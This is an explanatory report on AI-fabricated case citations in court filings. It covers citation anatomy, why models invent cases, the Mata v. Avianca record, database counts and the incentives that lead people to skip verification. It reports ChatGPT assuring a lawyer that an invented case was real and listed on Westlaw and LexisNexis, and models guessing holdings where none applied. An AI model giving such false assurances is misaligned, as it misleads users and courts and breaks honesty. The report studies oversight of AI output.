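# Fabricated court citations and the oversight of claims that are cheap to check

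## How an invented court case gets into a filing

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing that names a nonexistent decision or pairs one case's name with another case's number. Such citations were rare until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and lawyers and other court users began to draft with it and similar programs. By October 2026, a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving false material from AI systems (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). The false material is most often a citation.

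It usually takes a few minutes with a legal database to find out whether a cited case exists. Filings that cite invented cases therefore show what happens to oversight when checking is quick and people still do not do it. This matters outside the courts too, wherever people sign off on an AI system's work.

### What a citation is made of

Courts in the United States, England, Canada, Australia and other common-law countries follow precedent, which means they decide a question as earlier courts decided it, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. A lawyer who wants a judge to apply a rule therefore has to cite a decision that established it. The citation lets the judge and the other side find and read the decision, and it gives the argument an authority that the lawyer's own reasoning lacks.

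*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study of citation errors, includes the example *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). The case name comes first, followed by the volume number, 995. "F.2d" is the second series of the Federal Reporter, the books that print federal appeals court opinions, and 348 is the page on which the opinion should begin. The pinpoint citation, 352–53, gives the exact pages supposed to support the lawyer's point. The brackets contain the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in New York, and the year. Citations to many newer decisions use a commercial database number instead, such as "2019 WL 1396975" for Westlaw.

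The grand jury citation is correctly formed but false, and nothing in the citation itself shows that. Page 348 of volume 995 belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, a dispute over the joint trial of 48 asbestos claims. The Second Circuit decided *Malcolm* in 1993, so the citation's court, year and volume are consistent with one another. No case begins on page 348, however. New York courts cite *Malcolm* as starting at 346, and page 348 is in the background section of Judge McLaughlin's opinion, which gives statistics on asbestos lawsuits.

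### Why a language model can cite nothing

Developers train a language model to predict text using very large amounts of existing text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this method favours fluent and plausible output over accurate output. The form of a citation is easy to learn this way, because millions of examples follow the same pattern. But no rule connects a case's name to its volume number, so a model that has not learned that "Malcolm v. National Gypsum" is in volume 995 cannot work it out from the name.

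*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses patternless facts of this kind, such as birthdays. It compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. It proves that when false statements far outnumber true ones, a model fresh from its first training has an error rate in writing statements at least roughly twice its error rate in judging them. For patternless facts, this gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Case citations look much the same, since a landmark ruling appears in the training text with its number thousands of times, and an obscure one perhaps once. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports it as well established that models fabricate more about a thing the rarer it is in their training data.

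A second stage of training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to rank their models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Demir measured this guessing in law. He took passages in which a court cites a case, blanked out the description of what the cited case held, and had models choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he had removed the right holding, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models, running with little or no extended reasoning, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

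Citations guessed this way can look convincing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) audited the output of a model trained with rewards for producing citations. All twelve case names that the audit extracted passed a format check. One of them was "Bowers v. Hardy", which is close to *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court decision of 1986, and a reader can find out whether it is a real case only by searching a database. Newer models still fabricate citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations that came back. The share of fabricated citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

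### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors they found in real filings into five kinds. The crudest is the *non-existent case*. In a 2025 federal lawsuit in Nevada, a self-represented litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a decision that does not exist. A *name mismatch* joins a name to a number that belongs to a different case. A Pennsylvania lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, supposedly a ruling of that state's Superior Court, under a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. In this report, "fabricated citation" means either of these two kinds. An existence check finds both by looking up the reference to see whether the named case is there.

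The other three involve real cases cited by their correct names and numbers. A *wrong pinpoint* cites a page that does not support the point. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to correct about 40 errors, including several wrong pinpoints, in an emergency bankruptcy motion and its accompanying papers, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026). The firm blamed AI for some of the errors and attributed others at least partly to human mistakes, so a wrong pinpoint does not prove that AI wrote the brief.

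An *altered quotation* is a passage in quotation marks with words that the cited opinion does not contain. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court in *Chambers v. NASCO* on the courts' "inherent power to police themselves" and to punish parties who litigate in bad faith, but the decision does not contain the passage. People also alter quotations without AI. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, mentions a brief from before chatbots that quoted "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the original has "of" instead of "over".

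Finally, *misrepresented content* means citing a real case for something it does not hold. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation suit cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the defamatory words, but the opinion does not address that point. Catching any of these last three errors requires opening the opinion. Checking whether a case supports the claim it is cited for, called a support check, requires reading the case and sometimes arguing about what it means. One careless brief can contain several kinds of error. In *Enterprise v. Shvo* (2024), a New York court dealt with a lawyer who had filed an AI-written brief without checking it. Some of the quotations did not appear in the cited cases, and some of the cases did not support the principles he cited them for.

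### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case began in February 2022, when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca had the case moved to federal court and in January 2023 asked the judge to dismiss it because it had been filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts and was not admitted to the federal one, so he kept writing the papers and Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years at the same small firm, signed them.

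Judge P. Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, later reconstructed the research from the chat log and testimony. The firm's research subscription gave Schwartz limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for a claim under the Convention. It returned general statements but no cases. He then asked for case law in support, for "specific holdings", and for "more cases". None of these requests allowed for the possibility that no such cases existed. ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had made, and Schwartz never had the full text of any of them.

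On 1 March 2023 LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, named seven of them, and said the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but, by his own account, thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to access, and neither man withdrew the brief.

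The court also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions or have the case dismissed. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, again written by Schwartz, with texts or excerpts of all but one of the decisions.

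ChatGPT had produced six of the texts. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of three real appeals judges. It began as a claim over one man's death, became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Its own citations had most of the faults described above. They included cases that do not exist, a Supreme Court case under a number belonging to a different dispute, a quotation missing from its source, and a genuine ruling on lawyers' misconduct cited as authority on bankruptcy. Another text, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

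Castel now ordered LoDuca to show why the court should not sanction him, and on 25 May Schwartz admitted for the first time where the cases had come from. He attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and received the answer that it was, and that Westlaw and LexisNexis both carried it. At the hearing on 8 June he conceded that he knew of free websites where one can look up a decision by its citation, and that he had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet.

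On 22 June 2023, Castel ruled that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had sworn to papers without any inquiry and lied about the vacation. Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had every reason to suspect, and had claimed that ChatGPT supplemented his research when it had supplied nearly all of it. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He remarked that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up after Avianca's reply or after his April orders, so the penalty was for the six weeks of evasion at least as much as for the failure to look up the cases.

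The lawyers in *Mata* admitted that six cases were invented, while Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, counts nine. He also calls *Mata* the first federal case on the problem, which is true only of the United States. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that six weeks earlier a Western Australian court dismissed an appeal in which a self-represented litigant relied on fictitious authorities, perhaps with the help of a chatbot.

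### Who could have checked

An invented case has to get past several people before it can do its full damage. In order, they are:

1. The drafter, who can look up each case while writing. Schwartz did look one up, and carried on.
2. The signing lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, whoever signs or files a paper certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca made none.
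3. Co-counsel, meaning other lawyers on the same side, often a local lawyer who files for colleagues from elsewhere. In a Delaware matter, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports, the local lawyer received the brief at the last minute. The judge found all three lawyers at fault and fined the other two.
4. The opponent, who gains from exposing a false citation. Avianca's lawyers needed two weeks to file their reply.
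5. The judge's law clerk, whose job includes reviewing filings and verifying the arguments in them.
6. The judge. Past this point an invented case can enter a ruling, and Demir notes that judges' own orders are among the recorded matters.

For a self-represented litigant, the first two are the same person and there is usually no third. The last three did not make the claim, but the work of checking it falls to them whenever the filer's side has not done it, and Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider them poorly placed to do it. A longer chain does not guarantee a check. Sullivan & Cromwell had compulsory AI training, an office manual telling lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and a separate review of citations. The firm still filed a motion containing invented material, as it told the court in its letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026).

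### Why these cases test oversight

Supervision usually fails for several reasons at once, and it is hard to tell afterwards which ones mattered. Perhaps nobody could have known the truth, or finding out would have taken too much time or money, or no one in particular had the job. Most of these explanations don't apply to fabricated citations. Anyone can look up whether volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series has a case called *Varghese* at page 1339, and everyone who does will get the same answer.

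Looking up a case is also cheap, though more so in some countries than others. A Canadian tribunal described the task as "a simple search on CanLII", a free database that covers the whole country. Free American databases have gaps, so a case missing from one of them may still be real, and Liu and colleagues report commercial charges of up to $100 per query. This matters a good deal to a litigant without a subscription, but it hardly excuses a law firm that doesn't check.

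Whoever signs a filing is responsible for it. The failures are also public, because courts describe them in rulings that anyone can collect, whereas a company that catches a false claim in an AI-written report has no reason to announce it. Courts have responded to the same fault with penalties afterwards, rules that require filers to disclose their use of AI, and duties to confirm that the cited cases exist, so these remedies can be compared to some extent.

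The same briefs also contain claims that take more work to check. A brief can cite a non-existent case in one sentence and misrepresent a real one in the next. A search of a few minutes exposes the first error, while finding the second takes a careful reading of the opinion. Since the same lawyer signed both sentences and the same judge reads them, the errors differ mainly in how much work they take to check.

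## What the recorded cases show and what they leave out

Most counts of fabricated citations come from a single collection of court rulings, the *AI Hallucination Cases* database. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, started it in April 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had noticed how little data there was on AI fabrications in law and wanted to know whether they were a real problem. By 23 November 2026 he had listed 2,334 cases. Of the 2,203 cases in Demir's October paper, 1,264 were from 2026.

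### What counts as an entry

Each entry in Charlotin's list is a court decision, so a brief full of invented cases stays off the list if no judge writes about it. He includes a decision when the court discusses the use of AI in more than passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion.

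Most entries involve at least one invented case, but some involve only other problems, so the total is somewhat larger than the number of matters with fabricated citations. In the oldest entry, from April 2023, a Brazilian lawyer asked to join an election case with a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and the Superior Electoral Court fined the lawyer 2,604 reais. Other entries concern altered quotations, misdescribed cases, or decisions that a higher court has since overturned.

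A few entries fit the definition only loosely. One from May 2023 is based on a *Law Society Gazette* report about a case in Manchester, and Charlotin is unsure whether the court ever gave a formal decision. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (2026), a federal court in Kansas warned the plaintiff without determining whether the brief contained anything fabricated. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he built, and found at least two fabrications.

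Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. A few people send in many of the tips. Of fifty consecutive entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, ten credit the same contributor, Jesse Schaefer. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that Charlotin has not openly documented how he collects the data, and advises caution with the finer numerical detail. An entry also does not imply a penalty, since sixteen of those fifty matters ended with only a warning.

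### Who gets caught, and where

Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, analysed a copy of the database downloaded on 12 October 2026, which had 2,184 entries. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%, and dozens of other countries for the rest. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get in the United States. The 68% is therefore poor evidence that Americans file more invented cases than anyone else.

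Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The remainder are mostly expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives the American total for each year as it stood in late July, and Vaquill counted the lawyers' entries in October:

| Year of decision | All US entries, to 27 July 2026 (Langham) | US entries involving a lawyer, to 12 October 2026 (Vaquill) |
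|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

Lawyers were responsible for 40% of the American entries in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026. Their share fell only slightly even though they have had three years of bar guidance, training courses and news stories about colleagues in trouble, little of which reaches people suing without a lawyer. Lawyers may have become more careful but also taken up AI more quickly than other filers, which would hide the improvement.

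In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn studied the lawyers in more detail. Pfefferkorn started with 117 American entries involving lawyers or paralegals, downloaded in October 2025, and removed one duplicate and two matters that actually concerned self-represented litigants, leaving 114. Pfefferkorn identified each lawyer's firm from the court orders and, where necessary, the case dockets, and could usually find the firm's size on its website.

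Some cases involved more than one firm, so the study's 114 cases cover 129 firms and government offices. Lawyers practising alone account for 65 of the 129 and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers for 51, together 90% of the total. Eleven firms were larger, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them, a family-court lawyer, appeared in four within 30 days.

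The 90% figure does not show that small firms are more careless than large ones. Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and the study does not compare the 90% with their share of all court filings. If they produce most filings, they would account for most of the errors even if they were no more careless than large firms.

Courts seldom find out which program was at fault. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified one, and 18 of those involved a version of ChatGPT. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's or Lexis's, so lawyers who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its citations.

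Macintosh Zheng (2026) made a separate count for Canada in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, by searching published decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot verify an authority, and for discussions of AI. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, 42 courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of the decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. The true number of invented cases is probably higher, because in 54 of the decisions the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them.

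Self-represented litigants filed the invented cases in 87 of the Canadian decisions, or 78%, compared with 59% of the American entries. Part of the gap may come from administrative tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer. The two counts also use different definitions. In 29 of the Canadian decisions, the court did not establish whether AI had produced the fictitious cases, and Charlotin's rules would exclude at least some of those decisions.

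### Whether the number is falling

In the last week of November 2026, the American Bar Association's magazine, the ABA Journal, twice reported that cases were falling. One article, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026), attributes to Charlotin the finding that cases worldwide "have decreased this year". Yet his total had risen from 1,455 in mid-May to 2,334.

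The quarterly number of new cases fell during 2026, but the total kept rising because it is cumulative. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. These add up to 1,390, about one and a half times the 944 cases from all earlier years combined. Even if all 944 had come in 2025, that year would have averaged 236 a quarter, well below the 376 in the third quarter of 2026.

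The decline may be less firm than it looks, because Charlotin adds some decisions to his list late. The quarterly figures appear to go by the date of the court's decision. Social Science Space counted 719 entries around the turn of the year, and Charlotin has added at least 1,615 since then. At most 1,390 of those can be decisions from 2026, so at least 225 are older. At the start of 2026, the list was therefore missing about a quarter of the pre-2026 decisions it now includes.

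The counts for recent quarters will therefore grow too. The count fell by 86 cases, or 19%, from the first quarter to the third, and a gap as large as the one at the start of the year would more than cancel that fall. The gap is probably smaller this time, because by late November Charlotin had had almost two months to catch up on the third quarter. He added about 30 entries a week, whatever their date, from late January to mid-May, 35 a week from then until 10 October, and 24 a week afterwards, which suggests a later slowdown. The fourth quarter was little more than half over when he gave its count as 117, so it is too early to compare that quarter with the others.

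Courts also rule some time after the filing in question. In *Mata* the gap was almost four months, so a drop in rulings during the summer would reflect filings from the spring or earlier.

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and Henderson's article adds greater awareness of the problem. Less encouragingly, the errors may have shifted to kinds that courts notice less often. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements. A judge can't spot those by searching for the case name. Judges may also have stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them. Any of these would lower the quarterly count.

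### How often the models invent cases

If better models explain the decline, the models should also fabricate less in tests. In the longest series of tests, a Princeton experiment by Liu and colleagues, the fabrication rate fell steeply until mid-2024 and then rose again. The rise is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Each of the eight ChatGPT models tested had been the default for free users, so it was probably the one that self-represented litigants and many lawyers used at the time. The researchers asked for documents like those that had got real filers into trouble. They checked the citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, but did not count wrong pinpoints, altered quotations or misrepresented content, so the true error rates are higher.

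One invented case is enough to get a filer into trouble, so the rate per document matters more than the rate per citation. The eight models produced about eleven citations per document on average. If a brief has ten citations, and each has the same independent chance *r* of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰. That comes to 94% at the GPT-3.5 rate of about 25%, 12% at the best GPT-4o rate of 1.23% and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate of 6.57%. A low rate per citation can therefore still leave a large share of briefs with an invented case, although fabrications probably cluster in the same documents, which would make these percentages lower.

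The newer models also put more citations into each document, which gives the filer more to check, and they cite less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's output more than 500 times, while for GPT-4o the figure went as low as 105. A lawyer may recognise a landmark ruling without looking it up, but is much less likely to know an obscure one.

The experiment stops in late 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the models of 2026. The nearest evidence is Demir's test, in which the right answer was sometimes "none of these". GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six generative models, wrongly picked a holding most often, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often. That fits Charlotin's view that models are improving. But choosing a holding from a list is a different task from writing a citation, and the models tested were mostly small and cheap.

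### The missing denominator

Charlotin does not think invented material is a major problem. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," although he has a citation checker to promote and might gain from more alarm. Whether he is right depends on how many filings people now write with AI and how many errors the courts miss.

The number of recorded matters, *R*, is roughly a product of four things:

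*R* = *N* × *f* × *p* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *f* is the share of them that contain false material, *p* is the detection probability (the chance that someone notices a false claim and acts on it), and *c* is the chance that a resulting decision reaches the database. Only *R* is known, and for 2026 it is 1,390 matters. The number of affected filings would be about 2,800 if half of them ended up in the database, and 139,000 if one in a hundred did.

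Researchers have begun to estimate *N*. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, signs of AI-assisted drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. Such estimates can depend heavily on the detection method, and one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The Stanford team calibrated its own method by comparing filings from before ChatGPT with filings from Charlotin's database, where invented cases had revealed the use of AI. Because complaints mostly set out facts and cite few cases, the study does not show how many briefs people write with AI.

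If AI use has grown fast enough, the number of recorded matters could rise even while each AI-assisted filing becomes less likely to cite an invented case. Suppose that likelihood halves while the number of AI-assisted filings triples. Courts would then see 1.5 times as many filings with invented cases.

More attention also raises the count, even if filers behave as before. A judge who has read about *Mata* is more likely to look up an unfamiliar case, and a lawyer who has heard of the database is more likely to send in a ruling. American entries rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, the year Charlotin started collecting them and gave four or five interviews a week. His efforts cannot explain all of the rise, because Macintosh Zheng used the same kind of search for both years in Canada and found seven decisions in 2024 and 80 in 2025. Greater alertness among judges could have raised both the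 American and Canadian counts.

The wording of a database's warnings can affect which decisions a collector finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Westlaw alert set up to catch decisions about invented cases. The alert stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of its warnings about such cases.

For scientific papers, invented references can be counted against a known total. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Courts may catch a larger share, since a brief, unlike a scientific paper, usually has an opponent who gains by finding its mistakes.

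Nobody seems to have carried out a similar audit of court filings. Researchers would need to draw briefs at random, look up every citation, and do the same for briefs from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. Some briefs are easy to get. Liu and colleagues took 245 federal appeals briefs from CourtListener to build a test for citation-checking software. At three minutes per citation, checking ten citations in each of 1,000 briefs would take 500 hours. If one brief in a hundred contained a fabricated citation, the sample would contain about ten such briefs. Researchers could then estimate how many the same courts had received and compare that with the number their judges had written about.

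## Why a cheap check is so often skipped

Someone with a finished brief and a deadline can look up every cited case or file the brief as it stands. Checking will certainly take about an hour, while skipping the check has consequences only if the brief contains an invented case and somebody notices.

Economists treat many kinds of rule-breaking as a comparison like this. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. On this account offenders have the same basic motives as other people and differ only in their costs and benefits. Most filers who skip the check probably don't mean to deceive anyone, but they face the same sort of choice. For them, checking pays when

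*c* < *p* × *d* × *S*

Here *c* is the cost of checking the filing, *p* the chance that it contains a fabricated citation, *d* the chance that someone detects the fabrication, and *S* the filer's loss if they do. (The letters *p* and *c* had other meanings in the estimate of recorded matters above.) The loss includes any fine, lost clients, embarrassment and damage to the case.

### Twenty citations at $300 an hour

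Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour has a brief with 20 citations. Checking that each one exists takes three minutes, so checking them all takes an hour and costs $300. If the lawyer drafted the brief with GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations in the Princeton test, and each citation has the same independent chance of being false, then the chance that at least one is false is *p* = 1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰, or about 74%. Dividing $300 by 0.74 gives about $405, so checking is worth the cost if *d* × *S* is more than $405. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000, the amount of the *Mata* penalty, would be enough, since it comes to $500.

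The best GPT-4o release invented 1.23% of its citations. At that rate, *p* is only about 22%, and checking is worth the hour only if *d* × *S* exceeds about $1,370. The same one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000 no longer justifies it.

Better models therefore weaken the incentive to check, and can even lead to more invented cases reaching judges. A filer for whom *d* × *S* is $1,000 would check the worse model's briefs and remove every invented case before filing. With the better model, checking costs this filer more than it saves, so the filer stops, and about 22% of the briefs go to court with at least one invented case.

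If fabrications cluster in the same briefs, *p* is lower, so the loss needed to make checking worthwhile is higher. In the extreme case, where a brief's citations are either all real or all invented, *p* is the rate per citation, and *d* × *S* would have to exceed about $4,570 at the higher rate and $24,390 at the lower one. But a filer who knew this could check one citation instead of twenty, which would make the check much cheaper.

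### The inspection game

The formula treats the detection probability as fixed, but opponents and judges also choose whether to check the citations. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and a small example with made-up numbers shows how it works.

Checking costs the filer $300, and an unchecked brief contains an invented case half the time. If an inspector (the opponent or the judge) looks up the citations, any invented case comes to light and the filer loses $2,000. Looking costs the inspector $100, and finding an invented case is worth $500 to the inspector. On average, the two sides gain or lose these amounts:

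| | Inspector looks | Inspector does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Filer checks | Filer −$300, inspector −$100 | Filer −$300, inspector $0 |
| Filer skips the check | Filer −$1,000, inspector +$150 | Filer $0, inspector $0 |

If every filer checks, inspectors spend $100 on each inspection and find nothing, so they stop. Filers can then save $300 by skipping the check. Once all filers skip it, an inspection earns $150 on average, so inspectors start again, and filers go back to checking.

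In the only stable outcome, inspectors examine 30% of briefs and filers leave 40% unchecked. Checking a brief costs a filer $300, while skipping the check costs $1,000 on average if the brief is inspected, so filers have no reason to prefer either when 30% of briefs are inspected. Inspecting a brief costs $100 and brings the inspector $250 on average if the brief is unchecked, so inspectors gain nothing on average by inspecting when 40% of briefs are unchecked. Half of the unchecked briefs contain an invented case, so 20% of all briefs do.

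Doubling the filer's loss to $4,000 doesn't change the share of briefs that contain an invented case, which stays at 20%. Inspectors now need to look at only 15% of briefs to keep filers indifferent, and *s* stays at 40% because it depends only on the inspectors' costs and gains. Halving the cost of looking, to $50, reduces skipping from 40% to 20%. If a better model reduces the share of unchecked briefs with an invented case from half to a quarter, filers skip 80% of their checks, and 20% of briefs still contain an invented case. Inspectors catch more of these, because they now look at 60% of briefs.

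Real courts and lawyers adjust more slowly than this, and nobody appears to have tested the game against court data. A judge who looked up every citation, even if the checks rarely found anything, would also end the cycle. Still, the example gives a reason to take the inspector's effort of checking as seriously as the filer's penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of punishment affects offending more than a change in its severity. In the simple formula, doubling *d* has the same effect as doubling *S*.

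### The reasons lawyers gave

The calculation also assumes that filers know the odds, but many who were caught said they did not. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) collected the explanations that American lawyers gave to courts. Starting from Charlotin's database, the reporters obtained the records of dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

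In one California appeal, nearly all the legal quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and the lawyer said he had not known that AI programs often make up sources. For someone who believes *p* is zero, *p* × *d* × *S* is also zero, so no penalty is large enough to make checking worth the trouble. Liu and colleagues report that courts have noticed the same ignorance among self-represented litigants.

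Others ran out of time. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief, gave the drafting to a paralegal and did not review the result carefully. Lawyers in Michigan blamed an internet failure just before a midnight deadline, while they were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits. An hour on such a night is worth much more than $300 if spending it on checks means filing late. Filers who are short of time are also likely to have used AI for that reason, so those with the most to check may have the least time to do it. Pfefferkorn makes a similar point about small firms, where AI seems to offer a way to cope with thin staffing and crowded schedules.

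A New York lawyer pointed to the recent death of a spouse, and another described months of dizziness and confusion. A Hawaii lawyer had to pay $100 over a brief that a hired colleague had written. That lawyer told 404 Media that the news coverage hurt business, so the real loss was well above $100. The lawyer also thought that nearly all lawyers used AI to some degree and that it was a problem only for those who got caught.

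Lawyers gave most of these explanations to judges who were deciding on a penalty, and a bereavement or a tight deadline is a more sympathetic reason than not caring. The collection also leaves out lawyers whose invented cases nobody noticed, because they never had to explain themselves. It shows which reasons lawyers think a court might accept, and probably some of the true ones, but not how common each reason is.

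### Trusting the machine

A Louisiana lawyer checked the citations with Westlaw Precision, which the lawyer described as an AI-assisted research tool, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. Relying on a computer's answer without enough scrutiny is called *automation bias*. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that fluent, human-sounding text and opaque models encourage this bias among legal professionals. The argument is conceptual, and there is little direct evidence from legal work.

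Some evidence comes from people without lawyers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for a legal problem, together with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority verified the advice by comparing several models, and some posted it for other users to assess before acting on it. Most accounts did not mention verification. The paper's conclusion is that people acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them. That may well be right, but some people may have checked the advice without mentioning it in their posts.

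*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often than those who had not. The paper presents this as a reaction to the experience, but the cause could also run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications. As models improve, more users will never have come across a fabricated citation.

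### Missing what is rarely there

Even people who are trying to find errors miss more of them when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) quadrupled when the share of images with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Training does not remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and American airport screeners also missed more of the rare targets.

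People can become much worse at spotting things when those things are rare. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, after comparing searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 participants.

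Unlike a faint shape on an X-ray, a fabricated case is hard to overlook once someone searches for it, because the search either returns the case or does not. The rarity of fabrications should therefore cause fewer misses at this stage. It could cause more misses earlier, when the person decides whether a familiar-looking citation needs checking at all, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The fabrication rates of recent models are at least within the range that psychologists have studied. About one citation in 81 is invented at a rate of 1.23%, and about one in 15 at 6.57%. Someone who checked five briefs of 20 citations each would have a 29% chance of finding no invented citations at the lower rate, again assuming independence, and about a 0.1% chance at the higher rate. A clean run like that makes further checking look like a waste of time. One Washington lawyer, who had used Lexis's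 AI product since the previous summer, told the court they had never had a problem with it. The lawyer had ignored the product's warning to double-check the citations.

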